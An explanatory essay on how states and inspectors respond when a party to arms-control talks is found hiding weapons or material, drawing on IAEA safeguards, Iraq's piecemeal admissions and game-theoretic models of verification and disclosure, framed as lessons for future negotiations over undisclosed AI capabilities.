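# How negotiators respond to discovered concealment, and what this means for talks on undisclosed AI capabilities

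## What does it change when a party to talks is found to have hidden something?

Arms-control agreements limit the weapons that states may build or keep, and many of them depend on declarations. A declaration is a party's formal statement of what it has, has made or has done in the field under negotiation. Verification is how the other parties check that the statement is true and that the declarer keeps its promises. Concealment means deliberately leaving something out of a declaration, or hiding it from inspectors or negotiating partners. The Allies caught Weimar Germany concealing things in the 1920s, and international inspectors caught Iraq and North Korea in the early 1990s. Each time, the other side had to decide how to respond, and governments and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) could face the same decision if they negotiate over what AI systems can do. No breach has yet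 been discovered in an AI agreement with binding declarations, so the evidence comes from agreements on weapons, mostly nuclear ones.

### Why detection alone does not deter

Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, gave the problem its classic form. Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a memorandum for the research organisation RAND, argued that the risk of detection will not deter a potential violator unless he fears that the consequences will outweigh his gains. He considered four kinds of consequence:

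- the reaction of world opinion;
- the political reaction of the injured country;
- military measures by which the injured country restores the situation that would have existed without an agreement;
- military and political measures that go beyond restoration.

Iklé (1961), in *After Detection*, brought the argument to a wider public in *Foreign Affairs*, with a proposed ban on nuclear tests as his main case. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, recounts that Iklé expected little from most of these consequences. Iklé thought world opinion was weak because memories are short. Political and economic sanctions would weigh more on cautious violators than on adventurous ones, and the injured country might drop them to protect long-term policies it valued more than punishing a past violation. Restoration had a different flaw, which Iklé put in the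 cheater's words as "heads you lose, tails we're even", meaning that a cheater could gain by evading the agreement and would lose nothing if caught.

Some simple arithmetic, which is not Iklé's own, shows that flaw. Let p be the probability of detection, G the violator's gain if undetected, and L its net loss if detected. The violator gains on average from cheating whenever (1 − p)G is greater than pL. A response that only restores the earlier balance leaves L at zero, so the violator gains on average at any p short of certainty. If the injured country detects the violation but lets the violator keep what it gained, better inspection does not deter cheating. With a penalty, a 90% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating if the net loss is slightly more than one-ninth of the gain, while at 50% the loss must exceed the whole gain.

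So Iklé looked to measures beyond restoration. He thought a violation should settle any doubt about the cheating state's intentions, and that the injured parties should then give up negotiated restraint and rearm. He called this a double sacrifice, since they would have to pay more for defence and risk a sharper military competition. A state considering cheating can see that the injured parties may be reluctant to do this.

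Roberts lists nine things that had changed by 2001, several of them for the better. The United States had joined more than 30 arms-control measures, many treaties had acquired standing bodies to deal with compliance, and the UN Security Council had become the court of last resort. Others made matters worse. In a treaty with many members, a violation may threaten only a few of them. Middle Eastern states showed little interest in bringing North Korea back into compliance, as did East Asian states with Iraq. Rearming in response to a violation was also sometimes no longer an option. The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969 and was not going to rebuild them in answer to a Russian violation.

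He concluded that history offered few examples of states returning to compliance without a change of regime. That was fair in 2001, but in 2003 Libya disclosed and abandoned its nuclear-weapons programme under the ruler who had started it.

### Safeguards and non-compliance findings

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses declarations and inspections, known as safeguards, to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. States that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, including material they never declared. In its *Safeguards Glossary*, the IAEA (2022) gives deterrence "through the risk of early detection" as an objective and concedes that absolute assurance is impossible. Inspectors supply only p in the arithmetic above, so governments have to supply L.

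A non-compliance finding is a formal decision by a treaty body that a member has broken its obligations. Goldschmidt, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, divides the agency's procedure into five steps in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (2009). Inspectors report the matter to the director general, who passes it to the Board of Governors, a body of member governments. The Board then makes a finding, calls on the state to put things right, and reports the case to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. These last three steps may happen together or months apart.

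The Board can act without proof of a bomb programme. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, explains that the drafters of the standard safeguards agreement doubted that inspectors could ever prove diversion, so they let the Board act when the agency "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion". He takes the working standard to be the balance of probabilities. Before acting, the Board must give the state every reasonable chance to offer reassurance. Carlson also complained that nobody had settled what "non-compliance" meant. He reads it as a material breach, meaning a violation of something essential to the treaty's purpose. The IAEA's glossary, published four months after his paper, defines it as any violation of a safeguards agreement, but has no legal status.

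Carlson counts six states that the agency had reported by 2022: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. The Board found against Iran again in June 2025, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions, according to OODA Loop's *UN nuclear watchdog board finds Iran not complying with obligations*. A finding does not oblige anyone to punish the state. Goldschmidt notes that the Board reported Libya to the Security Council "for information purposes only" and praised the country's cooperation. Within months the United States had stopped applying one of its main sanctions laws to Libya.

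### Concealment, honest error and poor records

Carlson lists innocent reasons why a state may fail to declare nuclear material or even whole activities: misunderstanding, miscommunication, untrained staff, and a national regulator with too little independence or control. He distinguishes a discrepancy, which is an inconsistency that the state and the agency can easily resolve, from an anomaly, which could point to diversion and may go to the Board if it is not resolved. Because a failure to declare may be part of a plan to divert material, the state still has to show that it is not.

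To tell the cases apart, Carlson looks at the quality and quantity of the material, whether it fits a plausible route to a weapon, and signs of weapons research. Goldschmidt asks how long the failure lasted, whether the state deliberately hid it, whether military organisations took part, and how fully the state cooperated afterwards. An undeclared enrichment plant, which can produce the fuel for a bomb, fails nearly all of these tests, while a few old fuel rods missing from an inventory may pass them.

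South Korea and Egypt fell in between. South Korea had enriched uranium and separated plutonium in unreported experiments, which it disclosed itself in 2004. Egypt had left imported uranium compounds, fuel rods and facility designs out of its declarations. The Board expressed concern in both cases but did not make a finding of non-compliance. Carlson sees signs of weak oversight and poor training in both countries. Goldschmidt thinks both cases amounted to non-compliance, and that politics played some part in sparing South Korea a finding. These readings are compatible. Poor administration can explain even a serious failure to declare, and the Board has a reason to stop short of a finding when it wants a state to keep cooperating.

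### What a discovery says about the declarer

Discovering an omission reveals both the hidden thing, such as a site, a quantity of material or a set of experiments, and something about the party that left it out, which can matter far more. *Proliferation Alert!* (Findlay, 2015) recounts that the gap between what North Korea had reported and what inspectors first found was 60 grams of nuclear material. That amount was no threat to anyone, but it was evidence about the rest of the declaration. Although the agency's technical threshold for a discrepancy was 100 grams, the inspector Olli Heinonen wanted to take the matter to the director general, because he strongly suspected that there was more and because North Korea had been less than forthcoming even before its safeguards agreement was in place. After much argument, the safeguards staff told the director general.

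The rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, Bayes' theorem, shows how strong such evidence can be. The numbers here are an illustration and come from no real case. Suppose that before an inspection the other side puts the chance that a party conceals systematically at 30%. If the party does, inspectors have a 40% chance of finding an undeclared site. If it does not, they still have a 5% chance of coming across one, because someone forgot a store or kept a bad register. Then:

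P(conceals systematically | site found) = (0.30 × 0.40) / (0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.05) = 0.12 / 0.155 ≈ 77%

A single find raises the suspicion of systematic concealment from 30% to about 77%. A clean inspection would have lowered it only to about 21%, since inspections miss a systematic concealer 60% of the time. Trust therefore falls much faster than clean inspections can build it. The result also depends heavily on the 5% chance that an honest government would have an undeclared site turn up. If the country's records are so poor that this chance is 20%, the same find raises suspicion to only 46%. Much of the dispute that follows a discovery is in effect about this number, with the accused party insisting that such oversights are common and its accusers insisting that they are rare.

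The calculation estimates how likely a party is to be a concealer, but not what else the party has. Iraq illustrates this limit. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) describes how Iraq filed incomplete declarations after the 1991 Gulf War, blocked inspectors and destroyed banned items without letting anyone verify it. Its refusal to account for its chemical, biological and missile programmes strengthened the belief in Washington and London that it still held large stockpiles. After the 2003 invasion, coalition forces learned that Iraq had got rid of virtually all of them, most soon after the 1991 war. The American and British governments had correctly judged that Iraq was concealing things but were mistaken about what they were. A government in Iraq's position may expect punishment both for admitting more and for continuing to deny, which the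 political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer calls the cheater's dilemma.

### The possible responses

Once inspectors have found a violation, deterrence of that violation has already failed. What remains is compellence, the use of threats to make a party change what it is already doing, along with whatever might discourage the next attempt. The discovering side can:

- carry on as before, as Britain and France in effect did in 1935, when Hitler disavowed the military clauses of the Versailles Treaty and they protested and left it there;
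- inquire quietly at working level (IAEA staff have sometimes called extra access a "visit", to keep the politics out of it);
- confront the other side's leaders in private, by letter, by diplomatic note or in person;
- demand a new declaration, which may bring only a partial admission, where the party acknowledges some of what it hid and goes on hiding or denying the rest;
- accuse the other side in public, as the Obama administration accused Russia of building a cruise missile that the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned;
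- suspend the talks, or the benefits it had promised;
- impose sanctions, alone or through the Security Council;
- withdraw from the agreement, which frees it to rearm but ends its right to inspect;
- use force, as the United States and Britain did against Iraq in 1998 and again in 2003.

Governments usually combine several of these responses. When the United States learned in 2002 that North Korea had a secret enrichment programme, it imposed some sanctions but put most of its effort into a new round of talks. The order matters because some steps are hard to take back. Raising a matter privately first keeps both options open, since a government cannot return to a quiet inquiry after making a public accusation. Steps that make a threat more believable also make the promise not to punish compliance less believable, a problem the political scientist Reid Pauly calls the assurance dilemma.

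### What the case record leaves out

Koch and colleagues followed four cases of violation over many years: Germany under the Versailles Treaty, Iraq, North Korea, and a Soviet radar that broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Only the radar case ended both peacefully and in compliance. They admit that the sample may look skewed because every case involves a violation, but they answer that agreements nobody violated are rare. That deals with this objection, but not with the omission of violations that never entered the record.

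Some of those are concealments that nobody has found. For 61 states in 2024, the IAEA could conclude only that declared material had stayed in peaceful use, because it was still evaluating whether they had any undeclared material, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. This isn't evidence that any of the 61 is hiding something, but it means nobody can count how many parties conceal things, so a prior like the 30% above has to come from judgement about the particular party.

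Other cases are missing because they were settled quietly. Carlson mentions less serious instances of undeclared material that IAEA staff resolved without involving the Board. Findlay explains that the agency prefers to resolve breaches that are not too grave at the lowest political level, which lets the state return to compliance with its public record intact. He also complains that the agency has "swept under the rug" some states' troubling records for too long, and he wants it to publish its annual report on how safeguards are working.

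The well-documented cases are largely those in which quiet inquiry failed or came too late, so the published record probably makes quiet inquiry look less useful than it is. Public pressure, sanctions and force have mostly been used on the stubborn parties that remained, so any low success rate reflects those parties as much as the methods. Even in the famous cases, how much outsiders know depends on how the case ended. Koch and colleagues point out that the full facts about Iraq emerged only through war. North Korea's government is still in power and its files are closed, so outsiders cannot say how much of its early concealment they found.

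## Why do parties who are caught admit only part of what they hid?

Iraq's files, unlike North Korea's, are open to outsiders. Coalition forces captured many of the government's records in 2003, including recordings that Saddam Hussein made of meetings with his advisers. Historians can therefore compare what Iraq admitted with what it had and what its leaders said in private. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) and "Sanctions with Inspectors," the Iraq chapter of *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly, 2025), use these records to explain why Iraq made its admissions piece by piece. Other researchers put more weight on Saddam's fear that inspectors would help his enemies overthrow him.

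### The first declarations and the secret destruction

UN Security Council Resolution 687, which set the ceasefire terms in April 1991, banned Iraq from having nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. The IAEA would verify nuclear disarmament, and a new UN Special Commission, UNSCOM, would verify the rest. The resolution placed the burden of proof on Iraq, as the Arms Control Association explains, and linked relief from economic sanctions to disarmament. But relief was not automatic, as Braut-Hegghammer points out in an Oxford lecture, *Cheaters Dilemma* (2023). The Security Council, many of whose members had just fought Iraq, would decide when Iraq had done enough.

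Iraq's weapons scientists advised disclosing everything at once. They thought nobody could hide programmes with thousands of employees from inspectors who had the right to go anywhere. Hussein Kamel, Saddam's powerful son-in-law, overruled them and told the scientist drafting the nuclear declaration to leave out everything outsiders did not already know. Foreign governments knew much about Iraq's chemical weapons and missiles, because Iraq had used them against Iran, but far less about its nuclear and biological work. Iraqi intelligence officers had a few weeks to invent harmless purposes for the buildings involved, and they complained in memos that they could not maintain the story for months.

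Iraq's story broke down that summer, when inspectors photographed a convoy of 85 trucks leaving a base with equipment that had no use outside a nuclear-weapons programme. Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, went to Baghdad and offered the Iraqis a way to save face by suggesting that they might have misread the resolution and not realised they had to declare the equipment. They turned him down and insisted that no such programme existed, then admitted within days that it did. American officials came to call this pattern "cheat and retreat".

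In 1991, Iraq secretly destroyed thousands of chemical weapons and some biological ones that the inspectors had not found, along with most of the records that could have proved the destruction. The CIA judged in a later review, excerpted in Time, that the Iraqi leadership "appears to have panicked". When Iraqi officials began to admit the secret destruction in 1992, several independently said the reason was fear that revealing weapons nobody knew about would bring an attack.

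Iraq's decision to destroy weapons in secret did more lasting damage than the original lie. UNSCOM wanted to account for every warhead and every batch of chemicals, but Iraq could now offer only burnt and buried remains, which made its disarmament almost impossible to prove.

### From the defection of Hussein Kamel to the last declaration

In 1992 the inspectors privately told Washington and London that Iraq's weapons no longer threatened the region and that the remaining work was mostly accounting. Iraq accepted long-term monitoring in November 1993, after two years of objections. It hoped the Security Council would lift sanctions at once, but the Council did not. In October 1994 Saddam moved troops towards Kuwait to try to split the governments that supported sanctions, and then backed down.

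By early 1995 UNSCOM had firm evidence of a biological weapons programme, and Saddam's advisers argued over how to respond. Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, wanted to admit the programme because he thought this would help France and Russia argue for easing sanctions in stages. Kamel wanted to keep quiet about the weapons themselves. Iraq had hidden its biological work inside its chemical declarations, so a confession in one field would raise new questions about the others. As a compromise, Iraq acknowledged in July that it had made large quantities of biological agents but denied ever putting them into weapons. Braut-Hegghammer finds the denial absurd, since a state has little reason to make such agents in bulk and leave them in storage. Even so, the Security Council began to discuss easing sanctions.

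On 7 August Kamel defected to Jordan after quarrelling with other members of the regime. He told UN inspectors and American intelligence about biological warheads for Scud missiles, a crash effort to build a nuclear bomb before the Gulf War, and an illicit purchasing network in Europe. Within a week an Iraqi official had listed the programmes Kamel knew about and noted which ones Iraq had declared. Other officials boxed up documents, microfiches, computer disks and centrifuge parts and locked them in a henhouse on Kamel's farm. A security officer then hinted to the inspectors that they should look there. The Iraqis were clumsily trying to blame everything on Kamel, but the documents were real, and the CIA later concluded that Iraq's major concealment operations ended that year.

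Iraq also kept revising its accounts, known as "full, final and complete disclosures". In the July 1996 disclosure on missiles, Iraq reported important components it had never mentioned, and UNSCOM still did not believe it had a full account. The commission had meanwhile started to investigate how Iraq hid things, which involved asking to enter military sites and Saddam's palaces. In 1997 Madeleine Albright, the US secretary of state, publicly rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons. Saddam told his advisers that Iraq could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them.

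Iraq stopped cooperating with the inspectors in August 1998. In October the US Congress passed the Iraq Liberation Act, which made the overthrow of Saddam's government American policy. The inspectors left on 16 December, just before four days of American and British air strikes. According to the Congressional Research Service (2004), the inspectors had made considerable progress in dismantling Iraq's weapons but could not verify Iraq's claim to have destroyed them all.

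Four years later, in Resolution 1441, the Security Council found Iraq in breach again and gave it a few weeks to produce a new declaration. The Iraqis submitted thousands of pages in December 2002. Braut-Hegghammer found that officials had removed some historical information Iraq had declared in earlier years. Many of the activities it described could have had a civilian or a military purpose. The officials feared that mentioning them would help the case for an invasion, but the cuts made the declaration look evasive.

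### The cheater's dilemma

Braut-Hegghammer attributes Iraq's choices to the cheater's dilemma, in which neither further admissions nor continued denial seemed likely to end the sanctions. The argument between Aziz and Kamel illustrates this dilemma, because both men were trying to predict which questions an admission would provoke, and neither could name a reward that would reliably follow.

What happened next supports Kamel's reading. The UN had not suspected some of what came out after his defection, such as the work on biological bombs and spray tanks. The CIA's later assessments, which Pauly quotes, found that these disclosures strengthened the Western view of Iraq as a skilful deceiver. Iraq's most honest act since the war thus lowered its credibility. Gudrun Harrer reached a similar conclusion about the nuclear file in a 2014 history of the inspections, excerpted in Milan (2020), *Harrer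 on Iraqi WMD*. She thinks Iraq really tried to come clean between 1996 and 1998, but failed because in the first years it had admitted little that inspectors would not have discovered anyway.

Braut-Hegghammer's other theme is disobedience. She describes ministers who spent hours pleading with their staff to cooperate, telling them that the order was genuine and that the alternative was war. Some staff still refused. Others hid documents at home, including centrifuge designs buried in gardens, some hoping to profit from them and others waiting for the regime to fall. Saddam's senior officials did not believe him when he told them that Iraq had no weapons, and he kept asking them to confirm that nobody was running a programme behind his back.

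An inspector who finds a centrifuge design buried in a garden cannot easily tell whether the government or one engineer hid it. Outsiders who thought Iraqi officials did whatever Saddam ordered assumed that the government was responsible. In 1991 the leadership did order the concealment, and its subordinates carried out the order as well as they could. Disobedience matters more for 2002 and 2003, when the leadership wanted cooperation and only partly got it.

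### Admitting what the accuser already knows

Pauly accepts the dilemma but thinks Braut-Hegghammer blames Iraqi mismanagement too much for the outcome. In his account, the accusers were half of the problem because they never convinced Iraq that compliance would end its punishment. This is an example of the assurance dilemma, his general theory of coercion. He finds that Iraq admitted what it believed its accusers already knew and hid the rest, because only new information could make matters worse.

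Iraq made admissions when inspectors produced evidence, but kept the secrets it thought were safe. In 1991, it admitted its plans for a centrifuge plant at Al-Furat after inspectors presented evidence of them. It also admitted to Al-Atheer, a site for nuclear-weapons research, when shown evidence, although Saddam then let the inspectors destroy eight buildings there rather than explain what they had been for. Iraq continued to hide its centrifuge laboratory at Rashdiya, where workers stripped the building to its frame, removed the topsoil and built a replica without traces of enriched uranium. It also hid its records of missile propellant it had used up or destroyed, because the records would have revealed that it had made its own oxidiser.

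Kamel's defection comes close to a natural experiment. In May 1995 Saddam's advisers were recommending that Iraq admit as little as it could. By the end of August Iraq was handing over boxes of documents. The threat of punishment had not grown in those three months, and if anything international support for sanctions was weakening. The difference was that Iraq could no longer assume its accusers were ignorant. The test is imperfect because the defection also removed the man who had argued most effectively for concealment. But the list of what Kamel knew, drawn up within a week, is direct evidence of how officials were thinking.

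A government that was hiding live weapons programmes would also have admitted only what the other side could prove, so Iraq's partial admissions alone cannot show whether it was afraid or still cheating. Private records help distinguish the two. In August 1991 Saddam complained to his advisers that he had given up his missiles and his chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and received nothing in exchange, "not even a piece of bread". Shortly before the inspections ended in 1998 he assured them, "We have nothing; not even one screw." He had little reason to deceive these men about weapons they might have to use, although some of them evidently doubted him.

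The records do not clear Saddam for the earliest period. Mahdi Obeidi, who ran the centrifuge programme, recalled that Saddam ordered work to resume straight after the Gulf War and dropped the idea only under the threat of renewed force. Obeidi at first thought the cover-ups were meant to preserve the programme, but by 1993 he had decided that they were mainly a reaction to foreign pressure. Inspectors could not see this change in motive because they could observe only the behaviour, which stayed much the same.

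Pauly also concedes that his theory does not explain why Saddam let inspectors return in late 2002, when he had every reason to expect punishment whatever he did. Another difficulty is that the theory depends on what the accused party thinks its accuser knows, which Saddam misjudged. He believed the CIA was far better at spying than it was, according to The Vindicator's *The CIA misread Saddam*. The Foreign Service Journal (2010) similarly says he felt the United States must know the true state of his programmes. A leader who thinks his accusers already know he has disarmed will take their demands for proof as a pretext. By early 1996 Saddam's advisers were describing the demands that way.

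### Regime security and the Coe–Vaynman model

Some of Iraq's obstruction had more to do with protecting Saddam than with hiding weapons. UNSCOM's investigation led it to the Special Security Organization, which had hidden Iraq's weapons and also guarded Saddam. Inspectors wanted to search presidential palaces because they were large enough to hold banned equipment, but Saddam lived in them. The United States was meanwhile supporting attempts to overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. In recorded conversations, Saddam and his officials discuss whether a request from the inspectors would endanger the regime.

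Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, treat this as an example of a general problem, the transparency–security trade-off. Inspection thorough enough to prove compliance may also expose the inspected state to attack. In their model a monitoring state, A, bargains repeatedly with a state that might arm, B, over how to divide something both of them want. Each round runs as follows:

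1. A either makes an offer or takes a costly action against B, such as an attack, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. A costly action ends the game.
2. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring, and then accepts or rejects the offer. If B rejects it, the game ends in conflict.
3. If B accepts, it may secretly invest in arms. The investment costs k and succeeds with probability λ.
4. Before the next round, A may learn what B did. If B invested, A detects the investment with probability τ, which is higher when B is open. If B did not invest, A never gets a false alarm.

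In an arms-control deal B agrees not to arm, and A rewards it with better offers than it would otherwise make. B has no reason to cheat secretly if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

S is the value both sides save by avoiding arms and conflict, which is the most A can offer as a reward. G is how much better off B would be with the new weapons than under punishment, and δ, which is below 1, is the weight the parties give the next round relative to this one. The expression in square brackets is the chance that cheating is discovered, either because the weapons now exist or because monitors catch an attempt before it succeeds. The left side is B's expected loss from cheating, and the right side is its expected gain. Coe and Vaynman call the minimum τ that satisfies the inequality the transparency requirement. This minimum rises with B's potential gain from new weapons.

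They then add a security requirement. Monitors may learn where B's leaders sleep or how weak its army is, which would help A in a war. A's best alternative to the deal is to attack while B is open, and B's is to shut the monitors out and arm openly. If the two alternatives together are worth more than everything there is to share, no division can keep both sides in the deal. Openness raises the value of A's alternative, so the deal fails if B is too open. Suppose, for illustration, that deterring B requires an 80% chance of detection. No deal is possible if B can safely accept at most a 60% chance, but if it can accept up to 90%, any level between 80% and 90% will work.

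In the model, if monitors learned only whether B was arming, the two sides could always make a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat. Monitoring could then be as close to perfect as A needed. Neither side would be in a worse military position than without a deal, and both would save the cost of arming. Mistrust alone therefore does not prevent arms control in the model, but the other things monitors would learn can.

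Democracies have this problem too. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces partly because they would have shown how low its military stocks had fallen. The great powers did agree to limit large warships, which spies could count without inspectors.

Coe and Vaynman report that almost all the inspection visits Iraq's government obstructed involved sites connected with Saddam's personal security. This pattern fits the later 1990s better than 1991, when Iraqis drove nuclear equipment away from the inspectors. Fear for the regime also explains some of the gaps in Iraq's written accounts. Braut-Hegghammer notes that the security services had carried out much of the secret destruction and that Iraq had tested weapons on political prisoners. Officials could not fully describe the destruction or the biological programme without implicating the security services,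 and they talked among themselves about the Nuremberg trials.

The model fits Iraq less well in how it treats innocent states. It allows no false alarms, so a state that is not arming never looks guilty. Iraq had stopped arming but looked guilty for years because it had destroyed the evidence. Coe and Vaynman argue that permanent blanket inspections would still have satisfied Washington, and they cite the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion. That team worked after Saddam's government had fallen, so its success does not show what inspectors could have established while he ruled.

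### When does full admission pay?

A small calculation shows why partial admission can be the better choice for a government in Iraq's position. The numbers are invented. Suppose that relief from sanctions is worth 100. Full admission wins it with probability p, and otherwise brings further punishment that costs 30. Partial admission is worth 10, because it keeps sympathetic governments on side for a while. Full admission pays only if

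100p − 30(1 − p) > 10

which means that p must exceed 40/130, or about 0.31. A government that sees less than a 31% chance of relief does better by admitting part of what it hid. After 1995 Saddam and his advisers thought the chance much lower than that.

The accuser can influence this threshold. If the accuser already has the evidence and says so, a full admission reveals little, and a failed one might be worth −5 instead of −30. The threshold then falls to about 0.14. If a partial admission is sure to be exposed, making it worth −10 instead of 10, the threshold falls to about 0.15. If both conditions hold, full admission is the better choice even when p is zero, because −5 is better than −10. Iraq was roughly in this position in the weeks after Kamel's defection, and it handed over its documents. Treating those who confess more harshly raises the threshold. If a failed full admission is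 worth −60, the threshold is about 0.44.

Each partial admission that unravels also lowers p for the next round, which the calculation leaves out because it covers only a single choice. Suppose that p starts at 0.4. Full admission is then worth 22, compared with 10 for the alternative. If the government delays and the exposure of its half-truths cuts p to 0.2, full admission is worth −4 and is no longer the better choice. Jafar Dhia Jafar, who had prepared the 1991 nuclear disclosure, described a similar pattern in a remark that Harrer quotes: "One cover-up led to another, and another".

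### Was distrust of Iraq justified?

Many people at the time thought Iraq deserved all the suspicion it met. When it offered to readmit inspectors in 2002, the Heritage Foundation's *Disarming Iraq* warned Washington against letting Saddam make a "charade" of disarmament, as it said he had done from 1991 to 1998. Analysts also remembered having underestimated Iraq. Kenneth Pollack, who had worked on the Persian Gulf at the CIA, recalled in a 2004 essay (posted online by Brookings, 2016) that an earlier generation of analysts had thought Saddam much further from a nuclear weapon than he was. The CIA judged in October 1991 that Iraq was obstructing inspectors mainly to keep its options open, and Obeidi's recollections suggest this was a fair reading of Saddam's initial intentions.

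Iraq would have denied having weapons whether or not it was hiding any, so the inspectors could learn almost nothing from its denial. They were right to ask for proof that only a disarmed state could supply.

Distrust of Iraq became harder to defend when American intelligence agencies stopped letting evidence count against it. Coe and Vaynman point out that the agencies relied almost entirely on presumption when they concluded in 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons. Iraq was known to be good at hiding things, so the lack of direct evidence did not trouble them. But if finding nothing does not reduce suspicion, no inspection can clear the suspect. In a later review, which the National Security Archive (2012) obtained through a declassification request, the CIA faulted analysts for failing to look at Iraq's behaviour "through an Iraqi prism". The review found that they had missed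 real moves towards openness after 1995, or had taken them as further proof of deceit.

The absence of weapons in 2003 shows that the claims about existing stockpiles were false, and that sanctions and inspections had achieved far more than the governments imposing them believed. It does not show that those governments should have believed Iraq in 1995, when Iraq had just contradicted the account it gave in July, or that Saddam had given up such weapons for good. The Iraq Survey Group judged that Iraq destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, but that Saddam never abandoned his intention to resume chemical weapons work once sanctions ended. If that is right, it was reasonable to insist on long-term monitoring, but much less reasonable to treat his intention as evidence of an arsenal.

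Better admissions might not have prevented the war. Scholars still disagree about why the United States invaded, according to *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023). One school stresses fear of Iraqi weapons and terrorism, and the other a wish to preserve and extend American dominance. President George W. Bush said in April 2002, months before Iraq's last declaration, that he had decided Saddam had to go.

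Inspections resumed in late 2002 under Blix, who now led UNSCOM's successor. According to MERIP's *A Case for Concern, Not a Case for War* (2003), he told the Security Council that Iraq had "on the whole cooperated rather well". That winter Amir al-Saadi, the Iraqi official who dealt with the inspectors, proposed ways to settle the open questions about the weapons destroyed in 1991. Braut-Hegghammer reports that Blix considered the proposals workable within months, perhaps weeks, although the answers could never be complete because Iraq had destroyed the weapons in secret.

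## Should the evidence be put to the other side in private or in public?

Iraq usually admitted something only after inspectors showed they knew about it, and the inspectors reported to the whole Security Council. A government that learns of cheating from its own spies or satellites has more choice about who sees the evidence. It can show it only to the cheater, share it with a few allies or an inspectorate, or publish it.

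### The case for publicity

Most scholarship on international rules favours publishing evidence of violations. Exposure can put pressure on the cheater from its own public and from abroad, and it helps other governments organise a punishment. It also reassures governments that comply, because they can expect to hear when others cheat. Carnegie and Carson (2018) review this literature in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* before arguing against part of it. They note that studies of human rights typically find that condemnation improves the target's behaviour. That finding may transfer poorly to weapons, because neighbours often have reason to copy a government that arms in secret, but seldom one that abuses its own citizens.

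Publicity can also press governments to act when they would rather do nothing. Nutt and Pauly (2021), in *Caught Red-Handed*, argue that once proof is public, other states damage their reputations and look hypocritical if they fail to punish the violation. An accuser too weak to punish the cheater can therefore use publicity to push stronger states to do it. Iklé had little faith in world opinion, but this argument only requires the stronger states to care about it, not the cheater.

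### How exposure can encourage more cheating

Carnegie and Carson describe two ways that exposing violations can weaken a rule. In what they call the pessimism mechanism, a government learns that violations are more common than it thought and concludes that breaking the rule would do little damage to its reputation. Research on tax and alcohol laws has found that individuals can react the same way when they learn how many others break the law. In the threat mechanism, a government learns that a particular state is arming and arms in self-defence.

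They turn this into a game with three states: an enforcer, a violator and a bystander. The enforcer sees the violation, and the bystander does not. If the enforcer publishes, the violator either gives way and escapes punishment or carries on and pays a penalty. The bystander then decides whether to break the rule as well. The enforcer gains from every state that complies, and hiding a violation costs it a little, partly because the deception may come out later. In simplified form, if V is the value of one compliant state and s is the cost of hiding, the enforcer's payoffs are:

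| How the others react to publication | Publish | Hide |
|---|---|---|
| The violator gives way and the bystander complies | 2V | V − s |
| The violator carries on and the bystander copies it | 0 | V − s |
| The violator carries on but the bystander still complies | V | V − s |

The last column assumes that a bystander who hears nothing keeps to the rule. Hiding the evidence is then better only in the middle row, where the enforcer cannot reverse the violation and news of it would lead to another. If the bystander is suspicious enough to arm even without proof, hiding the evidence gains nothing.

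Carnegie and Carson tested the model on American records, many of them recently declassified, about states that secretly sought nuclear weapons after a norm against them had formed. For each state, they asked whether US officials at the time expected it to back down, how many other states the officials thought might follow it, and how well established the norm was. They then checked whether the US government shared or withheld what it knew.

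Washington held back its information on Israel, Pakistan, India, Iraq before 1990, and South Africa. In each case, officials doubted that they could reverse the programme and feared that other states would follow. Washington shared its information on Brazil and Argentina, where officials also expected defiance but worried less that other states would follow. It also shared its information on North Korea, Iraq after 1990, Taiwan, South Korea, Libya and Algeria, which it expected to back down.

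Israel's case shows most clearly why a government might keep such evidence private. By 1969 U.S. officials had concluded that Israel had a nuclear weapon and would not give it up. They feared that if this became public, Egypt and Syria would seek Soviet nuclear protection and states elsewhere would be less willing to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, warned that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself." The two governments agreed to keep the arsenal out of public view.

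Officials wrote these records for each other, not the public, so the records are good evidence of motive. They are weaker evidence that the officials judged correctly, because an official who does not want to quarrel with a friendly government has a reason to decide that pressure would fail. Carnegie and Carson reply that Iraq and India were not allies, and that American relations with Pakistan and South Africa improved and worsened over time. That is a fair answer to the claim that friendship explains everything, but friendship may still have influenced the assessments of Israel.

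The study also defines publicity very broadly, including confidential talks with other governments and officially authorised leaks to newspapers. It counts South Korea as a publicised case, although Washington avoided criticising the country officially. The study therefore explains when an enforcer tells others, but cannot settle whether a private confrontation works better than a public accusation.

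If an enforcer habitually hides violations, a nervous government may arm on suspicion even when nobody has cheated, a further drawback that Carnegie and Carson acknowledge. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a neighbour has a 10% chance of cheating and the enforcer detects every violation. If the enforcer always publishes what it finds, silence means that the neighbour is innocent. If it hides half of what it finds, silence still leaves a chance of about 5% that the neighbour is cheating (0.05/0.95).

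### Proof that would expose its source

A government may want to publish evidence of a violation but hold back because the proof would reveal how it was spying. Carnegie and Carson, in *Secrets in Global Governance*, call this a disclosure dilemma. Publishing helps incriminate the violator, but it also lets the violator adapt by changing its communications, hiding a site or arresting an informant. The dilemma disappears if the violator cannot adapt or already knows how the government is watching.

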